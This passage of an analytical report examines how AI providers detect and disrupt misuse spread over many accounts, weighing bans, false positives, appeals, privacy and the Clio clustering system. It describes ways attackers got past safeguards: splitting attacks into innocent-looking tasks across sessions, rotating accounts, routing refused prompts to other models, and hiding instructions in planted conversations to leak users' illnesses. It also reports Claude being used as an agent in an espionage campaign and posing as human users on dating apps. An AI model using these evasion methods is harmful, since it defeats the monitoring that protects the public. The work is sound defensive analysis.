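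Attribution means working out who is behind the accounts. A provider can ban a group of accounts once it knows that they belong together, but it needs more evidence to name a company or a government. Users sometimes supply that evidence. Operators of three Iranian propaganda campaigns hid their location with foreign phone numbers but then repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. Users can also lie about who they are. One actor designing a defence against torpedoes claimed to be an American manufacturer, but Anthropic concluded that the person was associated with a Chinese one. Anthropic expressed only low confidence that another actor, who was recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria, was a contractor for Chinese state security.

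In the chikungunya case, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and governments. The platform's operator was back within days. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

### What each action reveals

Anthropic lists warnings, suspensions and terminations among its possible responses to a breach of its rules. Providers can also choose milder or more far-reaching measures, which differ in how easily the provider can reverse a mistake and how much the suspect can learn from them.

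| Action | Can the provider reverse it? | What the suspect learns |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | There is nothing to reverse | Nothing |
| Warning | Yes, and the user keeps access | That someone noticed, and usually which rule is at issue |
| Slower service | Yes, apart from the lost time | Perhaps nothing, since a busy service is also slow |
| Identity check | It can drop the demand, but the user has already handed over documents | That the provider doubts the account |
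| Loss of a feature | Yes | Which ability caused concern |
| Ban | Yes, though work may have stopped in the meantime | That the provider has found this account |
| Report to other companies | Only partly, because they may already have acted | Usually nothing until one of them acts |
| Report to the police | Hardly at all | Usually nothing until the police act |

The harder an action is to reverse, the stronger the evidence should be. Suppose an action prevents harm H if the account is misusing the service and does harm C if it is innocent. If p is the probability of misuse, the action is better than doing nothing when

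p > C / (C + H)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an identity check does 1 unit of harm to an innocent user and prevents 19 units if the account is being misused. The check is then justified when the probability of misuse is above 5%. A ban that does 10 units of harm and prevents 40 is justified above 20%, and a police report that does 200 and prevents 50 is justified above 80%. In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, 23% of the flagged accounts were misused, which would barely justify a ban at these values and fall far short of justifying a police report.

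The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of H, which depends on how the suspect responds. A ban prevents little harm if the suspect has another account ready. Removing a feature may work better against someone who needs it. Guru and colleagues describe one such measure, in which Anthropic sends riskier security work through a verification programme so that defenders can still use its models for it. An unverified user may lose help with that work but keep the rest of the service.

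If a provider bans accounts as it finds them, the first ban warns the operators, who may move their work before investigators find the rest. Waiting until the whole campaign is mapped leaves victims exposed. Slowing service to suspected accounts is a possible compromise because it limits the damage without revealing the investigation, but it also punishes any innocent user among them, who gets no explanation and has no decision to appeal.

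### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of break-ins. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

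The operators built a program around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave these to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, which is a normal reason to request such jobs.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the campaign's peak, the attackers made thousands of requests, often several per second. This pace suggests automation, though an honest security firm might also automate its tests. The choice of targets was probably more revealing, since few security firms would test government agencies in several countries and a range of large companies at once.

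The campaign lasted longer than any one session, so the operators' program had to track its progress. Claude also wrote files that listed the services it had discovered, the credentials it had stolen and the stage each attack had reached, which let the operators resume after an interruption. A new session would have needed some of this information to continue the work, and that may have helped investigators connect the sessions. Anthropic does not say how it connected them, how many accounts were involved or how long the campaign had run before detection.

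Later cases show the same dependence on stored context. An operator who campaigned against the Muslim Brotherhood, apparently for officials of the United Arab Emirates, gave Claude a master file that repeated the mission across hundreds of sessions. Splitting work among sessions hides its purpose from a monitor that keeps no record of earlier sessions, but an actor who wants the AI to have that purpose in context must supply it again in each session.

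Anthropic spent ten days mapping the espionage campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The ongoing break-ins were a strong reason to act before the mapping was complete.

### Other ways of finding a campaign

In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news that favoured the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. The person used a custom program to request batches, each with 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, or 100 batches. That averages fewer than four batches per account, so each account could have shown fairly little activity. But the unusual format stayed the same when the person changed accounts, and Anthropic has since built detectors that look for the operation's patterns.

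An Iranian malware developer used free accounts under 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently when the developer split the work into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions. This is real-world evidence for the weakness that Brown and colleagues measured in simulated attacks, though Anthropic gives no success rate for the split requests.

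Sometimes the conversations contain no sign of the harm. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human users. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who bought coins to continue chatting. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says neither the payments nor the deception was visible in any exchange. However, the studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and developer documents showed features for hiding parts of an app from app-store reviewers, which a legitimate companion app would not need.

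Outsiders found some campaigns first. OpenAI told Anthropic about an actor who had returned to its platform after a ban, which led Anthropic to an account that produced political posts in Kenya in batches of exactly 50. The research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian operative who was writing material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of that material looked like a local journalist's work, but the operative had also explicitly told Claude to add pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and had produced forged government documents. Anthropic first identified the operation through the tip, even though the account held plenty of evidence.

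OpenAI relied on both content and context in a case it named "Peer Review" and disclosed in February 2025. A group of ChatGPT accounts asked for help with sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool and with debugging its code, as any software company might. But according to the pitches, the tool sent reports on protests in the West to Chinese security services, and the accounts were active during business hours in mainland China. The working hours are weak evidence and the claims could have been a salesperson's exaggeration, but they are more convincing together.

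### The 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what is common, so Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Anthropic summarised each account's activity and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

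The median actor used AI for 16 techniques. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used it for 30. Dozens of medium-risk actors used it for about as many, but the group received the maximum risk score of 100. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated at only 0.27 with the risk score. A monitor that counted suspicious techniques would therefore have had trouble picking out the most dangerous group. Guru and colleagues think the group differed mainly in chaining the techniques together with little human involvement.

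A better warning sign was lateral movement, in which an intruder goes from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 actors who used AI for this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. But the finding may be partly circular, because the researchers' scoring gives heavy weight to lateral movement and similar activities.

The share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI-assisted attacks are becoming riskier, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, which probably favours accounts with long records over those that contributed only a few requests to a larger campaign.

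The study also uses "accounts" and "actors" almost interchangeably. A person who spread an attack over 29 accounts could appear in the data as 29 minor actors instead of one serious one. This limits what the study can show about distributed campaigns, though it would not matter much for a list of popular techniques.

### Why single bans are weak

A ban ends an account, not the campaign it belongs to. Suppose a provider takes T days to detect each account and the actor takes R days to replace it. The actor then has access for a share of the time equal to

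T / (T + R)

If the provider takes 20 days to detect an account and the actor takes two to replace it, the actor has access about 91% of the time. Detecting accounts twice as fast lowers this only to 83%. If the provider recognises the actor's habits and closes each new account after one day, access falls to 33%. An actor with spare accounts does not have to wait, so access stays at 100% until the provider finds the spares too.

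Within weeks of the ban in the chikungunya case, the operator was developing the platform again through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform also began sending biology questions to other companies' models with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic found that the developers tested the system with prompts that Claude would normally reject, and a test failed if any of these prompts reached Claude. This routing meant Anthropic would receive fewer of the requests most likely to cause an alert, while Claude kept helping with the rest of the work.

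Bans also don't take away what the actor has already obtained. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a national phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local computers with a different AI model, so it kept working after the ban. A missile-engineering group in Yemen had built simulation tools that also worked without Claude.

If someone uses a stolen key, a ban may hurt the wrong person. One French-speaking hacker rotated stolen keys so that his requests blended in with the owners' requests. Cancelling a key stops the hacker from using it, but also interrupts the owner's business until the owner gets a new key.

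Providers therefore try to act against the whole operation. In its weapons cases, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the actor, and says that this shut down the entire operation. That claim depends on Anthropic having linked all of the actor's accounts. If it found nine and missed a tenth, it would have no way of knowing that the operation had survived.

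### What shared indicators can do

Companies can make it harder for an actor to move elsewhere by sharing indicators, which are details such as a web domain, IP address, file name or social media handle that others can search for in their own records. Searching takes little effort, and a company can share most indicators without disclosing its users' conversations.

A good indicator can connect many things that look independent. In one case, a French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites in around 20 languages. The sites shared a technical identifier that tied them to one operator account. Anthropic published the identifier, which a social network or hosting company could use to find sites missing from Anthropic's list.

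Many indicators don't last. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer recognised. An indicator based on the old file would miss the new one. Publishing an indicator can make it obsolete sooner, since the actor can read it too.

Other indicators match too many people. Anthropic found that two cases of Chinese state surveillance shared an exit point on a commercial VPN, a service that hides users' IP addresses. An exit point, like any shared address, is only a reason to look further.

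Descriptions of behaviour are harder to evade than addresses, but they can match honest work. The Kenyan operator used the same 50-post template to advertise shops, so a company that searched for the template alone could flag marketing staff as political propagandists. Anthropic investigated for itself after OpenAI's tip, which is a sensible safeguard, because if every company copied another's bans, one wrong attribution could shut an innocent person out of several services.

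Sharing information is especially useful when each company sees a different part of a campaign. The dating-app studio used Claude for its invented personas, another company's model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. Anthropic told the other companies what it had found, but they could act on the tip only if their records could identify the same studio. A shared indicator also would not have revealed the campaign unless someone had first recognised the activity as a campaign.

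### What the published cases leave out

Published cases show that providers can sometimes find misuse spread over many sessions and accounts, but not how often they do. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report and that they are not typical. Companies also have an interest in describing successful investigations, although Anthropic did include some failures. In one case involving Chinese security agencies, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting. In another, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

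Nobody can calculate recall per campaign from these cases. The September report describes nine influence operations, of which Anthropic found seven itself and two through outside tips. The count leaves out campaigns that nobody noticed, so seven in nine is not Anthropic's detection rate.

A provider could roughly estimate its recall by comparing its findings with an independent list of campaigns. If outside researchers named 20 campaigns and the provider had already caught 12 of them, its recall on that list would be 60%. The provider would have to record every tip, including those about accounts it had already banned. The estimate would apply mainly to campaigns that outsiders can see, such as propaganda, which eventually appears in public. Somebody who uses AI to plan a weapon may leave no public trace.

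Outsiders also have trouble checking who was responsible. The 2025 espionage report contains no technical indicators that other organisations could search for, and Anthropic does not give its evidence for attributing the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its shorter summary, which had given the rate as thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The mistake did not affect the attribution, but outside readers could not have found it without the underlying records.

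The September report gives outsiders more evidence to check. Anthropic published indicators for several cases, and some of its findings are consistent with independent reporting. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product from the company S2T. Anthropic says the product's capabilities closely match those of a platform that somebody later built with Claude. In July 2026, Microsoft reported on the same method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic attributes to the Russian espionage group. Microsoft's report supports the claim that the attacks happened, but only Anthropic can see how much of the work Claude did.

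The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained in response to the September report that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify and that the media repeat them without asking meaningful questions. The complaint is too sweeping for cases with published indicators or outside support, but it is fair for the biology cases, where Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. Anthropic says it withheld them because the people involved are working scientists who could be harmed if identified. An independent reviewer with access to the account records could check such attributions without publishing the names.

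## False positives and who bears them

Published cases also leave out people whom monitoring flagged by mistake. Even an accurate monitor can flag far more innocent people than culprits, because misuse is rare.

### One million accounts, 100 of them misused

Suppose a service has one million accounts, and people are misusing 100 of them. A monitor with a per-account recall of 80% and false positive rate of 1% would flag 80 of the misused accounts and about 10,000 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Only about 0.8% of the flagged accounts would be misused (the monitor's precision), even though the monitor would classify about 99% of all accounts correctly.

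If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

When misuse is this rare, the false positive rate matters far more than recall. Raising recall to 100% would add 20 true alerts and raise precision to only 1%. For half of the alerts to be true, the monitor could flag only about one innocent account in 12,500. By comparison, Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor refused something in 1.47% of benign conversations in one test.

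*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this argument to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy alone and ignoring how rare its target is. Axelsson's example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two break-ins. Even if the software flagged all 20, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

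False alarms also make real cases easier to miss. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson cites research on power stations and paper mills suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. He acknowledges that nobody had run such experiments with computer security staff. If they react the same way, a reviewer who finds one real case in every 126 alerts, as in the example above, will probably stop reading carefully.

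### A second check

Suppose a second check with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% examines only the flagged accounts. It confirms 76 of the 80 true alerts and about 100 of the 10,000 false ones, so the provider misses only four more misused accounts. Precision rises from 0.8% to 43%, which means most of the accounts flagged by both checks still belong to innocent people.

The calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. If both read the same conversations, the second will often repeat the first's mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 innocent accounts belong to people whose conversations closely resemble an attack, and the second check flags them all. It then confirms about 1,090 false alerts instead of 100, and precision is 6.5%. If it repeats half of the first check's mistakes, precision is 1.5%.

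Asking another language model to read the same log may add little. A second check helps more if it uses evidence the first one lacked, such as a client's confirmation that it hired the user to test its systems.

A provider can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm, which is costly, or ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. Waiting helps someone who set off an alarm by chance, but not someone whose ordinary work will soon set off another, and it gives a real attacker more time.

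### Who gets flagged by mistake

A monitor with a 1% false positive rate can wrongly flag some groups far more often than others. Suppose it covers a million users, 10,000 of whom work in computer security, and each month it wrongly flags half of the security professionals and 0.5% of everyone else. The overall rate is still about 1%, but half of the false alerts concern 1% of the users. If each month's result were independent, a security professional would have a one in eight chance of being flagged three months in a row, compared with about one in eight million for any other user.

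Security professionals look for the same weaknesses as attackers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), vulnerability research and malware analysis among the defensive work that relies on techniques attackers also use. Biology has a similar overlap, since someone developing a vaccine may need to know how a virus evades the immune system. These people often differ from attackers in their authorisation or their laboratory, which may not come up in a conversation.

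Teachers and novelists ask about dangerous subjects without intending to act on what they learn. A monitor that combines requests may be especially likely to flag novelists by mistake, because a good crime plot has to be plausible. A writer who asks about a poison, then its symptoms, then how the police would investigate has asked for much of what a murderer would want to know.

Safety researchers really are trying to get past the safeguards, so a more accurate reading of their requests won't clear them.

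Some people get flagged because of someone else's behaviour, as when a student shares a dormitory's IP address with a scammer. Employees can also get flagged when their duties change, for example when they cover for a colleague on parental leave.

### How one mistake spreads

A stateful monitor may use a mistaken flag as evidence against later requests. For example, a question about rat poison normally looks like a household problem, but it may look suspicious to a model that has just read ten saved questions about a fictional murder.

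When a provider links accounts, a false positive on one can affect the people who use the others. Suppose a company has 60 accounts, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag. If the provider suspends all of them when it flags any one, an innocent employee's chance of losing access is about 45%, compared with 1% if it suspends only the flagged account.

Some providers restrict whole organisations. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a business that uses OpenAI's most capable hacking models can temporarily lose access for everyone if its traffic looks too suspicious and it has not given each end user a separate identifier. If the business has assigned identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI says it is still calibrating its systems, which may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

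In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that the notice cited "a high volume of signals" of policy violations without saying what they were. Staff lost access to their conversation histories and to the connections between Claude and their other tools. Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, complained on X, and apologised for the inconvenience. Molina called the suspension a false positive.

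Anthropic told Belo that it had investigated the appeal, but *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) points out that the bad publicity may have prompted the reversal. The coverage does not show whether the signals came from one employee or many.

Shopifreaks' *Anthropic briefly suspended OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger’s account for suspicious activity* (2026) describes a similar case from the same month. Steinberger, a well-known developer who works at OpenAI, posted on X about the ban, and an Anthropic engineer publicly offered to help. He got his Claude account back within hours of posting, but most users could not attract that much attention.

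*Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who said they had lost their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, so it is unclear whether they lost their accounts through error, a deliberate policy or something else.

Researchers have also lost accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. It withholds most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. In the case it describes, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions,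 and blanket bans on payment cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes some figures on its enforcement. The latest come from *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July. The earlier ones come from *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. The last column is calculated from these figures.

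| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose about eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals rose about 25-fold. The faster rise in reversals may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them. The bans cover every kind of breach, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so many of them may be unrelated to campaign monitoring.

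The share of appeals that succeed is not a false positive rate, which depends on how many innocent accounts the service has. It doesn't give the monitor's precision either, because most banned users never appeal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received roughly one appeal for every 29 bans. If every unappealed ban was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts, or 0.4% of those it banned. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million.

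The true figure could lie outside that range. Fraudsters with spare accounts have little reason to appeal, and neither do innocent people who can easily switch to another chatbot. Anthropic decides the appeals itself, so the count misses wrongful bans it didn't recognise and includes any correct bans it lifted by mistake. It also leaves out wrongful warnings and other restrictions short of a ban.

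OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans, appeals or reversals. The company publishes complaint data separately under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says these data count warnings as suspensions and may record several actions for one piece of content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai.

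Reversal rates on other online platforms can be much higher. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU reversed around 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them. Those decisions include removing or hiding individual posts, so the 30% figure is a poor benchmark for bans at an AI company.

Meta's bans on Facebook and Instagram show how an appeal can fail to catch a mistake. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple with an English-teaching business and nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud, rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not request another review. Meta had announced in March that AI would handle more of both enforcement and appeals. If similar systems handle both stages, the appeal may repeat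 the original mistake.

Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools caused the bans the New York Times had asked about. Even if the 13% figure is correct, a reduction of that size would change little when false alerts outnumber true ones by more than 100 to 1.

### Milder measures and human review

When fewer than 1% of alerts are true, a provider can justify only measures that do very little harm to an innocent user. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026. If its monitors detected suspicious activity, OpenAI sent the request to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking, so a wrongly flagged programmer got a weaker answer rather than losing their account. OpenAI also began adding notices to tell users about the switch.

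Even mild measures can add up. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to the weaker model until the user joined a programme for verified users or the restriction lapsed. OpenAI said it planned to replace most account-level checks with request-level ones. That would spare people whose work regularly resembles an attack, but checks on single requests would miss the patterns across requests that stateful monitoring is meant to catch. One compromise is to use the account's history to choose cases for review and restrict only requests that look dangerous on their own.

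At ten minutes per alert, one person would need about 1,700 hours, or 42 working weeks, to review the roughly 10,000 alerts in the first example. An independent second check would reduce these to 176 alerts, which would take about 29 hours to review.

A reviewer can repeat the monitor's mistake. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that, according to the notice Belo received, Anthropic's team had reviewed the automated signals before the suspension. Reviewers need permission and time to look for other explanations, such as by asking the customer what the work is for.

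### Expiry, notice and appeal

Deleting old evidence protects people whose innocent requests slowly accumulate, but it also helps patient attackers. A more targeted option is to stop counting only the evidence a reviewer examined before clearing an account. Otherwise the same ten questions about a fictional murder could trigger another review the following month. If a reviewer mistakenly clears a real attacker, however, the attacker's earlier requests no longer count. Keeping those requests on file, but out of the automatic score, would let a later reviewer reconsider them.

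Restrictions can also expire. OpenAI tells API customers to contact support if they need access back "before the 7-day period ends", which suggests that a mistaken restriction normally lasts no more than a week. That may still be too long for a company responding to a cyberattack.

An appeal is more useful if the user knows what they are accused of. Belo could only deny wrongdoing, because the notice named no rule. A provider has some reason to be vague, since a detailed explanation would show an attacker what to change. But it could name the rule and the approximate dates without revealing how it detected the activity. With those, Belo could have started looking for what led to the notice.

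According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, banned users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Individual users banned for breaking the company's usage policy can also log in to export their data, which limits the damage from a wrongful ban.

Appeals cost money as well. Anthropic received about 2,200 a day in the first half of 2026. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 60 full-time staff. Automating the reviews would be cheaper, but an automated reviewer that sees only the original evidence is not an independent check.

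### Verified access for professionals

A provider can also collect evidence before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme that lets verified security professionals use the company's models for work that might otherwise trigger restrictions. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. OpenAI has since added separate levels of approval, each limited to particular people or services, projects and models.

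OpenAI's programme provides independent evidence that a second reading of the same log cannot. But approval makes an account more valuable to a thief, and the programme shifts part of the burden of false positives onto flagged users, who have to hand over documents to keep doing legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges that the programme may not suit everyone. A similar programme for other subjects would not help a novelist, who has no obvious credential to show.

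### Safe harbours for good-faith research

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies promise not to sue people for good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) and to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Both promises would cover attempts to make a model do things its usage policy forbids, because safety researchers often need to test this.

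In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep them confidential for an agreed period such as 90 days, and avoid harming users or accessing their data. The protection would depend on what a person did, so claiming to be a researcher would not be enough. Longpre and colleagues also want someone other than the company to make the final decision about whether a researcher acted in good faith, because the company might otherwise use that decision to punish embarrassing research.

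One proposal for protecting researchers' accounts is to let universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance and give them access through the organisation's API keys. The provider could trace any misuse to the organisation, which would be responsible for it. This would help a monitor distinguish an approved tester from an unknown person probing the model. However, organisations might avoid riskier projects, and the provider could choose only friendly partners.

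Another option is an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers, that restores the accounts of good-faith researchers after a suspension. People without a sponsoring institution could use it, but they would lose access while they waited for a decision. They would also have to trust the process before starting their research, which matters because Longpre and colleagues say the fear of suspension already leads researchers to delay work or choose less sensitive topics. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, and they acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who were deterred from doing the research at all.

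OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, introduced a standard safe harbour that organisations can adopt for good-faith AI research (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reports that this safe harbour builds on an earlier US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research.

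HackerOne says its framework offers clear authorisation and legal protections. But legal protection does not prevent account suspensions, as Longpre and colleagues point out. A company that adopts the framework would still need to identify researchers' accounts to its monitor or to the people who review the alerts.

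## Privacy and legal limits on monitoring

A provider needs records of earlier sessions to catch a campaign and to clear the innocent people its monitor flags. But privacy rules generally require companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and to be careful about combining records they collected for different reasons. If a provider deleted every conversation overnight, it could not connect the parts of a harmful task that someone requested on different days. Keeping everything for years would create a searchable archive of its users' illnesses, debts and family quarrels, though nearly all of those users would be innocent.

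### What a monitor has to keep

A monitor does not always need the full text of old conversations, but it has to keep something.

| Record | What a monitor can do with it | What it can still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Reread old requests in the light of new ones | Everything the user wrote |
| Summary | Recognise a purpose that runs through many sessions | The subject, which may be the user's health or politics |
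| Embedding | Find similar requests on other accounts | Much of the wording, if someone converts it back into text |
| Score | Add up weak evidence | That the provider once suspected this user |
| Metadata | Link accounts | When and where the user was online, and who shares their card or connection |

Reducing a conversation to a summary, an embedding or a score does not make it anonymous. A summary such as "The user asked how to tell her husband about an HIV diagnosis" is very private if it is stored with an account number. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that a program could often reconstruct short texts word for word from their embeddings, which look like meaningless numbers. A score reveals the least about what someone wrote, but it can do more damage than the text, because someone who sees only a high score for violence cannot tell that it came from a crime novel.

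The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, even indirectly. It still covers a record whose name has been replaced with a code if the company can look up the code. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) cites three criteria for anonymous data from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The data must contain no combination of attributes unique to one person, nobody must be able to match it to information about the same person elsewhere, and it must not support a meaningful conclusion about an individual. The data used in a campaign monitor fails the second criterion because the monitor works by matching records that belong to the same actor. A provider can keep less data or protect it better, but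 it cannot make the data anonymous and still use it to find someone.

### How Clio describes groups

Some questions about misuse concern groups, and a provider can answer them without identifying anyone. Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) explains that a small model first reads each conversation in a sample and extracts attributes, such as the language, the number of turns and what the user wanted. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out names, places, contact details and all other proper nouns. A conversation about a bill from a particular hospital might become "the user asked for help disputing a medical bill".

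Clio then turns each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers and sorts the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering method. It places k centres so as to make this total as small as possible:

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖eᵢ − cⱼ‖²

Here eᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and cⱼ is the centre of cluster j, so the formula adds up the squared distance from each conversation to its nearest centre. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. Anthropic does not publish its values of k, because they would help people work out how much coordinated activity could escape notice.

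For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads 50 summaries from the cluster and the 50 closest summaries outside it, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that contains private information. Analysts see only the clusters that pass this check, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones.

Tamkin and colleagues measured privacy at several stages of summarizing and clustering 5,000 conversations, using a model that rated text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which counts as private. The figure fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and none scored 3 or below. The model rated about 98% of 1,237 test cases correctly, but the private details in those cases were fictional ones that the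 researchers had inserted. Such details may be easier to spot than a revealing combination of ordinary facts.

The descriptions were also fairly accurate. Clio assigned 94% of about 19,000 synthetic conversations to the right broad category. Accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a similar set about harmful subjects, partly because the Claude models that wrote and read the conversations were evasive.

Analyzing conversations in groups can protect innocent users. Clio showed that Anthropic's safety filters were wrongly flagging résumé help, security-related programming questions and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. It also found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded they were coordinated and removed them.

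### From the group back to the account

Anthropic had to identify those accounts to remove them. Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety investigations use Clio without minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and that staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised employees can see these results. The privacy measurements describe the research version of Clio, so they do not show how much the safety version reveals.

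Anthropic had good reason to remove the minimum group sizes, because a rule that hides small groups also hides one person with three accounts. Even without those minimums, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, since it looks for patterns that recur in many conversations. They also say Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

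Research and enforcement have not stayed entirely separate. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The researchers saw only aggregated results. When a cluster showed people breaking Anthropic's rules, the company passed the aggregated data to its enforcement team. This reveals much less than sharing the conversations would, but it means data produced for research also serves enforcement.

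### Leaks from summaries

Removing names and merging conversations into groups makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) tested whether an outsider could extract one user's illness from the published descriptions of these groups. The outsider plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that they end up in the same group, and hides instructions in them for the models that write the summaries. The researchers ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 real conversations from a public collection and added synthetic medical conversations as targets.

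An attacker who knew only the target's age, gender and one symptom identified the illness in 39% of cases when the copy used Claude models. Guessing from the same facts without Clio's output succeeded in 22%. In a more cautious version of the attack, the attacker guessed only when the description named an illness. This produced a guess in 17% of cases, and every guess was right. The attack worked less often as Clio processed more conversations. With 100,000 conversations, it extracted the illness of about 2% of the targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

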